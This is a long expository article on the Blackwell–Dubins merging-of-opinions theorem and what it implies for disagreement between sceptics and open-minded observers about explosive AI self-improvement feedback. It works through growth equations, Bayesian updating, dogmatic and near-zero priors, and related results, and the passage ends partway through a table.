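# Merging of opinions and dogmatic priors about explosive AI feedback

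## What are the observers disagreeing about?

In probability theory, opinions merge when observers who start with different beliefs come to make the same forecasts as shared evidence accumulates. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the standard theorem in 1962. If two observers see the same data and update by Bayes' rule, they end up agreeing about the future, provided neither rules out what the other thinks possible. An observer's probabilities before the data are the *prior*, and the probabilities after it are the *posterior*. Statisticians call a prior dogmatic if it gives probability zero to something another observer thinks possible, and the theorem does not cover that case.

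The theorem bears on a current dispute about artificial intelligence. AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. Some researchers think this loop could make progress grow faster than exponentially, an outcome called *explosive feedback* here. Others give that outcome a probability of zero, or so close to zero that it doesn't affect their forecasts.

Both camps look at much the same public record. Its best-known piece comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, which estimates a "time horizon" for each major AI system. This is the length of software task that the system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call METR's plot of these estimates a key source of guidance in a field where researchers' opinions "diverge wildly". As examples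 of the divergence, they cite *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast takeoff, and the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, both from 2025.

The record has not settled the matter, partly because several curves fit it. METR fitted an exponential to its points. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 frontier systems from the same data and found that the turning point, after which growth slows, had already passed on 6 June 2025. Their curve had about a twelfth of the exponential's squared error, but they acknowledge that this comparison proves little, because METR had fitted its line to a different target, the logarithm of the horizon. Their data stop at a system released in November 2025, and METR's plot kept climbing through its last point in May 2026. That climb counts against their forecast of an early plateau, but less against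 their more general claim that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

Two imaginary observers can represent the dispute. The *sceptic* has probability measure P, which assigns a probability to everything the record might come to contain, and gives explosive feedback a weight p that is zero or tiny. The *open-minded observer* has probability measure Q and gives explosive feedback a substantial weight, say one half. Neither denies that AI helps with AI research. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET (a policy research centre at Georgetown University), some observers see the early stages of a self-improvement loop, while others see something closer to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Both descriptions could reasonably fit the same workplace at the same time.

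### The feedback loop and its equation

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The modern version assumes less about where the loop starts. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, from the research organisation Forethought, simulates a loop in which better AI supplies more cognitive labour for AI research, which yields better software and so better AI, while the computing power for experiments stays fixed. The open-minded observer's case relies on how much research labour AI could add. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, who point out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research and that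 copies of a capable system could add the equivalent of millions more.

More labour does not guarantee faster progress, because the easy ideas go first. Economists have a standard equation for this tug-of-war:

dA/dt = c₀ · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is effective research labour and c₀ is a constant. The parameter λ measures returns to research effort (duplicated work drags it down), and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises. Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware runs twice as many artificial researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting gives the feedback equation, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write it (with a different letter for the exponent s):

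dA/dt = c · A^(1+s), where s = λ − β = β(r − 1) and r = λ/β

The ratio r is the *returns parameter*. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of c · A^s. When r equals 1, s is zero and the growth rate is constant, so A grows exponentially. When r is above 1, every improvement in A raises the growth rate.

When r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, even though AI is doing all of the research. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, s is −0.2 and each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 13%. A sceptic can therefore accept the whole feedback loop, including full automation, and still expect progress to slow. The observers disagree about whether returns to research effort more than offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

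For the opposite case, Li and colleagues borrow the central estimates of Chan and his co-authors, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, for illustration only. These give r = 1.386 and s = 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes only 76% as long as the one before. If A starts out growing at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, the first doubling takes 3.94 months because growth speeds up along the way. The next takes 3.0 months and the one after that 2.3. The infinitely many doublings take 16.65 months in total, at which point the equation "blows up", meaning that A becomes infinite.

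In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord writes this equation as dA/dt = kA^r, using r for the whole exponent. His r is therefore 1 + s, or 1 + λ − β, not the returns parameter λ/β. Both quantities cross 1 at the same point, so the threshold is the same, and they are also equal whenever β is 1. Otherwise they differ. For example, λ = 1 and β = 0.5 give a returns parameter of 2 but an exponent of 1.5.

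### Three kinds of growth

*Exponential* growth has a constant percentage rate. *Superexponential* growth has a percentage rate that keeps rising. *Singular* growth is superexponential growth whose equation reaches infinity at a finite date. People often treat the last two as the same because any r greater than 1 in the feedback equation above produces both. Ord's main point is that growth can be superexponential without being singular. The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate, equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months.

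| Months | Exponential | Superexponential, never infinite | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 6 | 2.52 | 3.04 | 3.15 |
| 9 | 4.00 | 6.29 | 7.35 |
| 12 | 6.35 | 15.0 | 26.4 |
| 15 | 10.1 | 42.5 | 377 |
| 18 | 16.0 | 148 | past the blow-up date |
| 24 | 40.3 | about 3,930 | past the blow-up date |

The singular column solves the feedback equation with s = 0.39. The middle column solves dA/dt = gA(1 + s·ln A), where g is the common starting growth rate. Ord uses the family of equations it belongs to to show that growth can outpace every exponential and still stay finite at every date. After three months the exponential and singular columns differ by 5%, which a noisy measurement could easily hide. The two accelerating columns differ by only about 3% after six months. By month 15 the singular column is 37 times the exponential one. These numbers illustrate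 the equations and are not a forecast. They assume that research is fully automated from month zero, which is not yet true.

Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²) and stays finite at all times, even though the early growth looks like the run-up to a singularity. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, returns measured over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

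Delay also matters, because a new system improves the research workforce only after someone has trained and deployed it. Li and colleagues prove that if deployment takes any fixed time, however short, their deterministic version of the equation no longer blows up. With r = 1.386 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months, which is still far faster than exponential growth. Ord reaches the same conclusion by treating progress as discrete trips around the loop. Singular growth needs the time per trip to shrink towards zero fast enough, and he thinks it very unlikely that it can. Explosive feedback should therefore mean any superexponential growth that AI-driven AI research produces, whether or not it is singular. Believing in explosive feedback doesn't require believing in an actual infinity. Ord expects real progress to level off at some ceiling, and the question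 is how far and how fast it goes before then.

The observers also have to agree on what A measures. Ord gives the example of chess, where researchers usually report steady, linear gains in Elo rating. Elo is logarithmic, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period. Similarly, a quantity can grow superexponentially while its logarithm does not, although singular growth, which reaches infinity in finite time, is singular on both scales. Time horizons raise a related problem, since Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the sceptic and the open-minded observer have different scales in mind, they can disagree about explosive feedback while agreeing about everything that will happen.

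### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose they have settled that, and data arrive. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the sceptic's p is 0.001, which is odds of 1 to 999. If the sceptic then sees data that are 100 times more probable with explosive feedback than without it, the odds become 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. A second, independent set of data of equal strength raises the odds to 10,000 to 999, or 91%, and a third raises the probability to 99.9%.

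The open-minded observer, starting at even odds, reaches 99% after the first stretch. The gap between the two therefore widens from 50 percentage points to 90, before it shrinks to 9 and then to 0.1. The evidence multiplies both observers' odds by the same factor, so the open-minded observer's odds always remain 999 times the sceptic's. This is true even after the first stretch, when the evidence might seem to be driving them apart. The difference stops mattering only because both probabilities end up close to 1.

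This picture assumes that the observers assign the same likelihoods. "No explosive feedback" covers steady exponential growth, a plateau and much else, so the likelihood ratio depends on how an observer divides probability among them. A sceptic who expects a plateau and one who expects steady exponential growth will calculate different likelihood ratios from the same surprising year.

### What people mean by "dogmatic"

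In arguments about AI, people use "dogmatic" for at least three different states of mind.

In the strict sense, a *dogmatic prior* sets p to exactly zero, and the term should keep that meaning. Prior odds of 0 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 100, or of a trillion, are still 0. An observer who starts with this prior and updates by Bayes' rule will never assign explosive feedback a positive probability, whatever the record contains.

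A *near-zero prior* has a tiny but positive p. In conversation it can sound like a dogmatic prior, since a person who thinks the chance is one in a trillion will usually say "no". But evidence can overcome a near-zero prior. Six independent stretches of data, each with a likelihood ratio of 100, bring odds of one in a trillion to even. The amount of evidence needed to persuade such an observer is therefore definite, and people can state it and argue about it. The Blackwell–Dubins condition depends on what an observer rules out, so a positive p, however small, does not by itself violate it.

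Another observer is openly uncertain about r but spreads the prior only over values that rule out an explosion, for instance evenly between 0.4 and 1. New data shift this person's estimate and narrow the uncertainty, so the person can truthfully report having updated. But if the real r is 1.386, the posterior concentrates at the upper limit of 1 and stays there, because p was zero from the start.

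It is easy to arrive at this position without deciding on it. For one of their models, Ge and colleagues gave the parameters very wide priors, yet every possible setting makes capability level off in the end. They offer the model as one plausible alternative and say that continued exponential growth is plausible too, so the charge of dogmatism would be unfair to them. A forecaster who adopted that model alone would have ruled out singular growth by choosing a type of curve. (The open-minded observer can pick up a zero in the same way: a smooth spread over r gives no weight to r being *exactly* 1, which is to say to perfectly steady exponential growth.)

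To find out which of these a sceptic is, one can ask what record of progress, however unlikely, would make them put r above 1. This is more useful than asking how confident they feel, since all three may answer "very". A sceptic with a near-zero prior can describe such a record, even if it is an extravagant one. One who holds p at zero on purpose should reply that no record would do it. One who only ever spread belief over values of r up to 1 may not know, and may want to change the prior on hearing the question.

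## What does the Blackwell–Dubins theorem say, and why is it true?

According to Giovanni Parmigiani's summary of the theorem in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (2012), rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree once they have enough data in common. Blackwell and Dubins defined "not too opinionated" and "agree" exactly, but they did not specify how much data is enough.

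### Paths, forecasts and distance

Suppose we observe an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … one item at a time. The items could be coin tosses or the measured time horizons of successive AI systems. A *path* is one complete sequence, and an *event* is a set of paths. "The third toss lands heads" is an event that three tosses settle. "The share of heads tends to 0.65" is also an event, though no finite number of tosses settles it. The sceptic's measure P and the open-minded observer's measure Q each assign a probability to every event of either kind.

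After n items, each observer conditions on what has arrived and so holds a *forecast*, which is a probability for every event given x₁ to xₙ. The gap between the two forecasts is

dₙ = the largest value, over all events B, of |P(B | x₁…xₙ) − Q(B | x₁…xₙ)|

This is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the observers agree on the probability of every future event and 1 when some event is certain for one and impossible for the other. Opinions merge when dₙ goes to zero.

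Merging in this sense is much stronger than agreeing about the next item. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives an example of two observers who come to agree about the next item but never merge. Both expect every item to come from a normal distribution with variance 1, but one expects a mean of 0 and the other expects item number m to have mean 2/√m. After 100 items, their forecasts of the next one differ by only about 0.08, and that gap keeps shrinking. But the small differences never stop adding up, so anyone who saw a complete path could tell with certainty which observer was right, and dₙ stays at 1. Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, studied a weaker kind of merging that requires agreement only on forecasts of the near future, and only at almost all times. For someone planning five years ahead, the weaker kind may be all that matters.

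### The condition and the conclusion

Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Blackwell and Dubins proved that if Q ≪ P, then dₙ goes to zero with probability 1 under Q. If P ≪ Q also holds, then dₙ goes to zero with probability 1 under P too, so both observers are certain that their forecasts will merge.

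Absolute continuity depends only on which events each observer gives probability zero. If one observer gives an event probability 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, that does not violate the condition in either direction. But Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that an observer who gives an event one chance in a million is not absolutely continuous with respect to one who gives it zero, even though the two may seem close.

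The direction of the condition matters too. Suppose a coin has an unknown chance θ of heads. A narrow observer spreads belief evenly over values of θ between 0 and ½, and a broad one spreads it evenly from 0 to 1. The narrow measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the broad one, so the narrow observer is certain that they will come to agree. The reverse is not true, and the broad observer gives agreement a probability of ½. If θ is above ½, the broad observer becomes sure of it, the narrow one never can, and dₙ goes to 1. QuantEcon simulated 40 such coins for 3,000 tosses each, and every distance ended within 0.004 of 0 or 1. Whether a sceptic about explosive feedback meets the condition therefore depends on which possibilities the sceptic's prior gives zero probability.

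Absolute continuity is close to the weakest condition that guarantees merging. In *Merging and Testing Opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) show that if P gives every finite history a positive probability and merges with Q, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P. Nielsen and Stewart relax the condition slightly and find that an observer must then be certain that either consensus or polarisation will occur. The narrow and broad observers above are a simple case of this.

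Nielsen and Stewart think that Bayesian rationality does not require people's priors to meet the absolute continuity condition. Absolute continuity is always relative to some other measure, and no one has said which measure a rational person's prior should be continuous with. When outcomes form a continuum, there is no single measure with respect to which all the others are absolutely continuous. Nielsen and Stewart also consider a 1992 suggestion by the philosopher John Earman that shared decisions about what gets probability zero might help to define a scientific community. If so, the opinions of a community's members would merge by definition, but that would not settle whether a particular group of researchers, such as the people arguing about AI takeoff, forms a community in this sense.

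### Why it is true

In 1957 Blackwell proved a special case, about the digits of a random number, that already contains the main idea. Let the path be the decimal expansion of a number between 0 and 1. One observer, with measure P, thinks all numbers are equally probable. The other, with measure Q, thinks larger numbers are more probable, with density 2x. The distance between P and Q starts at 0.25. Suppose the first digit is 7. The number now lies between 0.7 and 0.8, where Q's density rises only from 1.4 to 1.6, so Q's forecast of the remaining digits is almost uniform and the distance falls to 0.017. If the second digit is 3, it falls to 0.0017. The distance shrinks because each new digit makes the interval ten times shorter, and a smooth density is almost constant over a short enough interval.

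The only path on which this doesn't happen is the one where every digit is 0. The number then stays in an interval that starts at 0, and however short the interval, Q's density there rises from zero to twice its average, so the distance stays at 0.25. Both observers give this path probability zero, so it does not contradict the theorem.

The general proof, in the form that QuantEcon gives it, replaces the density with the likelihood ratio between the two observers:

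Zₙ = Q(x₁…xₙ) / P(x₁…xₙ)

In the digit example, Zₙ is the average of Q's density over the remaining interval, so it rises from 1 to 1.5 after the digit 7 and then falls to 1.47 after the 3.

The first step is that Zₙ is a *martingale* under P, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. To see this when each item has finitely many possible values, multiply each possible next ratio by the probability P gives to it and add up:

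Σ P(x | x₁…xₙ) · Q(x₁…xₙ, x) / P(x₁…xₙ, x) = Σ Q(x₁…xₙ, x) / P(x₁…xₙ) = Zₙ

The sums run over all possible next items x. For instance, after a 7, the ten possible values of Z₂ are 1.41, 1.43 and so on up to 1.59, which average 1.5.

Next, the mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that can never go below zero converges with probability 1. Suppose Zₙ kept swinging between 1 and 2 forever. A gambler could buy whenever it touched 1 and sell whenever it touched 2, and would make unlimited money from a fair game, which is impossible. So Zₙ settles to some limit Z∞. The condition Q ≪ P ensures that the probability Q gives to any event is the P-average of Z∞ over the paths in that event. Without the condition, Q could put weight on a set of paths that has probability zero under P, and Z∞ would miss that weight.

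The same fact shows that Z∞ is positive on almost every path under Q. The probability under Q that Z∞ equals zero is the P-average of Z∞ over paths where Z∞ is zero, and that average is zero.

Now compare the two forecasts. By Bayes' rule, once n items are in, the ratio of Q's probability to P's probability for the rest of the path is Z∞/Zₙ. Total variation distance is half the average amount by which this ratio departs from 1, which gives

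dₙ = E_P[ |Z∞ − Zₙ| given x₁…xₙ ] / (2Zₙ)

Here E_P is the average under P. After a first digit of 7, Z∞ lies between 1.4 and 1.6 and its average departure from 1.5 is 0.05, so dₙ is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. After a first digit of 0, Z∞ lies between 0 and 0.2. The average departure is again 0.05, but the denominator is only 0.2, so dₙ is still 0.25. On the path of endless zeros, the numerator and denominator shrink in proportion, so dₙ stays at 0.25. On almost every path under Q, the denominator tends to a positive number, so it is enough to show that the numerator goes to zero.

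This does not follow immediately from Zₙ converging to Z∞, because the numerator is an average over all the paths still possible, and a few of those might have an enormous Z∞. We can handle those paths by splitting Z∞ into the parts below and above some large number M. For the part below M, the departures are bounded and go to zero, so their conditional average goes to zero too (Hunt's lemma). The part above M contributes, in the limit, at most twice the amount by which Z∞ exceeds M on the actual path. Z∞ is finite on that path, so the excess is zero for a large enough M. The numerator therefore goes to zero, and so does dₙ.

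The distance dₙ need not fall at every step. In a QuantEcon example with five possible worlds and two observations, it starts at 0.200. The first observation raises its expected value to 0.233 under Q and 0.300 under P, and the second brings it to zero.

### Two observers and a coin

In QuantEcon's main example, two people watch flips of the same coin without knowing its chance of heads, θ. Their priors belong to the Beta family, in which Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + 1, b) after a head and Beta(a, b + 1) after a tail. The *tails observer* starts with Beta(1, 8), which is what a uniform prior becomes after seven tails in a row, and expects heads about 11% of the time. The *heads observer* starts with Beta(8, 1) and expects heads about 89% of the time. Both priors give positive density to every θ between 0 and 1, so each observer's probability measure is absolutely continuous with respect to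 the other's.

The distance between them starts at 0.99. QuantEcon then simulated 600 tosses of a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads. Heads came up 64.3% of the time, and the distance fell to 0.23. It is still that large, even though the two observers' forecasts of toss 601 differ by barely one percentage point, because dₙ measures agreement about the entire future, including the coin's long-run share of heads. After 600 tosses one observer's estimate of that share is still slightly higher than the other's, and the uncertainty around both estimates is small enough for the difference to matter.

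The table gives the average distance for a coin with θ = 0.65, next to the gap between the two forecasts of the next toss. QuantEcon computed the average distance exactly for 100 tosses and more. The gap after n tosses is always 7/(n + 9).

| Tosses seen (n) | Gap on the next toss | Distance on the entire future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.18 |
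| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.06 |

For large n the distance is close to 5.85/√n, so halving it takes four times as many tosses. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses.

The likelihood ratio of the tails observer's prior to the heads observer's tends to ((1 − θ)/θ)⁷. For θ = 0.65, the data end up about 76 times more probable under the heads observer's prior. As the ratio settles, new tosses stop favouring either observer, because their predictions converge. The heads observer started with the better prior, and the ratio still reflects that, but the advantage no longer affects what either of them expects.

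Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover this coin. If θ is 0.65, the share of heads tends to 0.65 with probability one. But both observers have smooth priors over θ, so each gives that event probability zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing on such events. The opinions still merge because of a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. It implies that, for a fixed coin, the posterior from any smooth prior that is positive around the true value ends up close to the same normal curve, centred on the observed share of heads with variance θ(1 − θ)/n, so the two observers' posteriors end up close to each other.

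To get a case that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does cover, QuantEcon drew θ at random from the tails observer's prior, once for each of 80 paths. The average distance was 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Over the same span, the share of paths with a distance below 0.30 rose from 14% to 68%. The five slowest paths all had θ below 0.004, where the heads observer's prior density is almost zero. At θ = 0.0036 it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, against nearly 8 for the tails observer. Because the density is not exactly zero, those paths eventually merge too, but 2,000 tosses are far too few.

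### What agreement does not include

The theorem gives no rate of merging; the coin example's rate was calculated for its two particular priors. The theorem implies only that the expected distance under Q equals half the average remaining gap between Zₙ and Z∞, and how slowly that gap closes depends on the priors. How fast a near-zero prior moves has to be calculated separately.

Over any finite stretch, shared evidence can even push people apart. Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts and an election with four candidates, the first two from one party and the other two from another. The first expert gives the candidates probabilities of 1/6, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/4 of winning, and the second gives them 1/2, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/6. Then candidates 1 and 3 win their primaries. The first expert's probability that the first party will win the election drops from 5/12 to 1/3, while the second's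 rises from 7/12 to 2/3. Each has reasoned correctly. The first expert had thought candidate 1 the weakest of the four, and the second had thought the same candidate the strongest. Nielsen and Stewart show that this happens exactly when the evidence has a likelihood ratio below 1 for one observer and above 1 for the other. (Two observers who share the same likelihoods, like those who update on the same r, cannot split in this way.)

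Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two people with the same mistaken prior are at distance zero from the first day. Pomatto and colleagues note that the theorem has a second reading, in which Q is the process that actually produces the data. Merging then means that the observer's forecasts become accurate, provided the true process is absolutely continuous with respect to P. This is a demanding requirement. Suppose the true value of θ is 0.65. Someone with a smooth prior over θ gives that exact value probability zero, and the distance between their forecast of the entire future and the true one stays at 1 forever, although their forecast of the next toss still converges to 0.65. For the entire future to merge with the truth, the prior would have to put positive probability on the exact true value.

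The theorem is about forecasts of the record, so observers whose forecasts merge can still disagree about what produced the record. In the coin example, observers who agree about future tosses also agree about θ, because both accept that, given θ, the tosses are independent and each lands heads with chance θ. But suppose they only hear a reporter's account, and the reporter announces heads every time. The coin might have two heads, or it might be fair and the reporter might be leaving out the tails. Both hypotheses make the next report certain to be heads, so no number of reports changes the odds between them. If one observer starts at 2 to 1 for the two-headed coin and the other at 1 to 2, they keep those odds even though their forecasts of future reports agree perfectly. The theorem also assumes that each observer learns the reports themselves with certainty. An observer who doubts whether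 the reporter really said "heads" needs a different updating rule, and disagreement can persist under it.

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem concerns two agents who start with the same prior and receive different private information. If their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on, then the numbers must be equal. Blackwell and Dubins's observers instead start with different priors, receive the same information, and don't need to know each other's opinions. The people arguing about explosive feedback start from different priors, so Aumann's theorem gives no reason to expect them to agree. They are closer to Blackwell and Dubins's observers, though the match isn't exact, because staff at AI companies see results that outsiders do not.

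### Why countable additivity matters

The proof also assumes that probabilities are *countably additive*, which means that for any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Everyone accepts this rule for finitely many events, but the infinite version is more controversial. Leonard Savage's axioms, the usual foundation for treating probabilities as personal opinions, do not require it.

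The theorem can fail without countable additivity, which ensures that the probabilities of all finite histories fix the probability of every other event. If probabilities are only finitely additive, two measures Q and R can agree about every finite history and still disagree about events that concern the whole infinite path. Let P be a mixture of the two, say half of each. Any event that is negligible under P is negligible under Q, so Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. But no finite history is evidence for Q over R, so P never moves towards Q. Pomatto and colleagues show that a finitely additive measure merges with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it exactly when it isn't a mixture of this kind. All countably additive measures meet this condition, as do some others.

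They connect this to whether a test can expose a forecaster who knows nothing. The test must be one that any honest expert expects to pass. If forecasters may announce any finitely additive opinion, an ignorant one can choose at random from a suitable list of opinions and be almost as likely to pass as an honest expert, however the data turn out. If they may announce only opinions for which the merging theorem holds, some such test exists that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably beat.

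### Convergence by the observers' own lights

The theorem's conclusion holds "almost surely" under the observer's own probabilities. Earman complained that the phrase can serve as a "rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept". Clark Glymour had made a similar point in 1980 about the related theorems on convergence to the truth, which show only that rational Bayesians are certain they will come to believe the true hypothesis, not that they will. If the actual path lies in a set that both observers give probability zero, the merging theorem does not apply to it.

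Gordon Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) gives the most developed version of the objection ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Suppose an agent sees an infinite string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the string eventually becomes constant. Every finite string is consistent with both answers. Call the agent open-minded if, whatever digits it has seen, some continuation would bring its probability for "yes" to at least one half and another would bring it below. Belot constructs a string that alternates forever between these two kinds of continuation. An open-minded agent that sees this string changes its mind infinitely often, so its probability never converges to the correct answer.

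Belot shows that, in the topological sense, strings like this are typical and the strings on which the agent succeeds form a negligible set. But the agent must assign a total probability of zero to the strings on which it fails. It is as certain of success here as it would be when estimating the bias of an ordinary coin, where success really is almost guaranteed. Belot concludes that Bayesian rationality requires a kind of arrogance.

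Simon Huttegger replies that convergence on questions about observations is a minimal requirement for anyone who learns from experience, not a sign of immodesty. He cites the philosopher James Joyce's 2010 observation that the complete data would logically settle any such question, whatever the prior. That is true, but Belot's agent only ever has a finite initial part of the data, and the problem is that its answers don't converge as that part grows.

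A better reply concerns the word "typical". *Pride and Probability* (2024) stresses that the objection depends on a topological notion of size, not a probabilistic one, and that the two can disagree completely. By the topological standard, the typical infinite sequence of coin tosses has no long-run share of heads, because its running share keeps swinging between 0 and 1. Yet nobody would call it arrogant to expect a fair coin to come up heads about half the time. Belot notes that every countably additive prior on an uncountable space of this kind gives probability zero to some topologically large set. One can take this as evidence that all such priors are biased, as he does, or as a reason not to use topology to judge a prior. The second reading seems more natural when the observer has good reason to think that chance produced the data, but it is weaker when someone may have picked the sequence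 to mislead.

The choice of question also matters. Whether AI progress will go on accelerating *forever* has the same form as Belot's question, since any finite record is consistent with both answers. Whether it will accelerate over the next five years is different, because five years of data will answer that question whatever the sequence.

Some Bayesians instead give up countable additivity. They can then be modest about learning the truth, because they can assign a positive probability to their own failure to converge. But merging can fail without countable additivity, so they can no longer cite Blackwell and Dubins as a reason to expect agreement. Finitely additive credences can even approach certainty in a false hypothesis.

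*Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) proves a convergence result without relying on the observers' own probabilities. If two forecasters keep issuing probabilities for the whole infinite future, either the data discredit at least one of them or their forecasts converge in total variation. In Vovk's game-theoretic approach to probability, a forecaster is discredited if a gambler who bets at the forecaster's odds, and never risks more than an initial stake, can become rich without limit. The revised version, *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023), extends the result to forecasters in the tradition of Richard Jeffrey, who held that evidence need not make anything certain. The result does not determine in advance which forecaster will fail. But if the forecasts of a sceptic and an open-minded observer do not converge, then however certain each is of being right, at least one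 of them will lose to such a gambler.

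## Do zero and near-zero priors meet the theorem's condition?

The theorem requires the sceptic to give positive probability to every event that the open-minded observer thinks possible. A sceptic can meet this requirement with a tiny positive p, but not with a p of exactly zero. Showing this requires stating each hypothesis exactly, as a probability measure over complete records.

Li and colleagues supply a suitable pair of laws. In the random version of their feedback equation, improvements arrive one at a time, each multiplies A by some factor, and the wait before the next one follows an exponential distribution. The *steady-growth law*, S, keeps the arrival rate constant. Under the *feedback law*, F, each improvement multiplies the arrival rate by e^ℓ, for some positive ℓ. If each improvement doubles A and the exponent s is 0.39, as in the earlier example, then ℓ is 0.27 and each improvement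 raises the arrival rate by 31%. If the first wait averages 4.5 months, then under F the second averages 3.4 months and the third 2.6, while under S every wait averages 4.5.

### Any positive weight is enough

Suppose the sceptic thinks that one of these two laws is true and gives the feedback law a weight of p. The sceptic's measure is then

P = (1 − p) · S + p · F

For any event B, P(B) is at least p · F(B), because the other term cannot be negative. So if p is above zero and P(B) is zero, F(B) must be zero too, which means F is absolutely continuous with respect to P. This holds even if p is one in a trillion. If p is zero, the argument fails because the inequality no longer limits F(B).

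The open-minded observer mixes the same two laws but gives F a weight of q, say one half, so that Q = (1 − q) · S + q · F. An event with probability zero under P has probability zero under both S and F, and therefore under Q. The same reasoning works with P and Q exchanged, so the condition holds in both directions and both observers are certain that their forecasts will merge.

For mixtures like these, the distance between the two forecasts takes a simple form. If the observers' posterior weights on the feedback law after n observations are pₙ and qₙ, then

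dₙ = |qₙ − pₙ|

This is because the forecasts differ only in how they weight the same two components, and the components are at distance 1 from each other, as explained below. The distance in the theorem is therefore the gap that went from 50 percentage points to 90, then 9, then 0.1 in the earlier Bayes' rule example.

If the feedback law is true, the ratio Zₙ used in the theorem's proof tends to q/p, which is 500 when p is 0.001 and 500 billion when p is one in a trillion. The proof only requires this limit to be finite. But no single amount of data is enough for every p, because any finite record has a finite likelihood ratio, and a sceptic who started with a small enough p will still think explosive feedback improbable after seeing it.

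The game theorists Kalai and Lehrer call a weight like p a "grain of truth". A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they mix the true law with anything else. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer used the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to argue that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another, and so end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, object that this assumes a lot. There are uncountably many candidate laws, and no observer can give each one a positive weight. If there were only countably many, doing so would be easy, and refusing to would look dogmatic. A grain of truth therefore presupposes that the observer knows of some countable list that contains the true law. In the dispute over AI feedback, the sceptic must put positive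 weight on the right feedback law, or at least on the ones that the open-minded observer takes seriously.

### Why zero is different

If p is zero, the sceptic's measure is simply S, and the question is whether S gives any probability to the records that F produces. In 1948 the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani proved a result that settles this. As QuantEcon presents it, the result concerns records made of independent observations, where the two laws agree on which values each single observation could take. The laws for the whole infinite record are then either absolutely continuous with respect to each other or mutually singular, with nothing in between. (Mutual singularity is a relation between measures, and has nothing to do with singular growth.)

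To find out which case holds, one calculates an overlap for each observation, the integral of √(f · g), where f and g are the observation's densities under the two laws. The overlap is 1 when the densities are identical and 0 when no value is possible under both. If the infinite product of the overlaps is positive, the laws are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, and if it is zero, they are mutually singular.

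For two exponential waits with arrival rates a and b, the overlap works out as 2√(ab)/(a + b). Numbering the waits from k = 0, the rates are a constant c under steady growth and c · e^(kℓ) under feedback, so the overlap of wait k is

2e^(kℓ/2) / (1 + e^(kℓ)) = 1 / cosh(kℓ/2)

With ℓ = 0.27, the overlaps begin 1, 0.991, 0.965, 0.923 and keep falling towards zero. Their product is 0.10 after ten waits and about 0.00000025 after twenty. The product goes to zero for every positive ℓ, so the two laws are mutually singular.

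The same calculation shows which other departures from steady growth a sceptic can safely ignore. The table compares the steady law with three alternatives. In the first, AI help multiplies the arrival rate by e^(0.2/k) at the kth improvement, an increase of 22% for the first improvement, 11% for the second and 7% for the third. The second is a permanent 10% increase in the arrival rate, and the third is the feedback law.

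| Alternative to steady growth | Product after 10 waits | After 100 waits | Entire record | Relation to the steady law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up that fades away | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 | absolutely continuous both ways |
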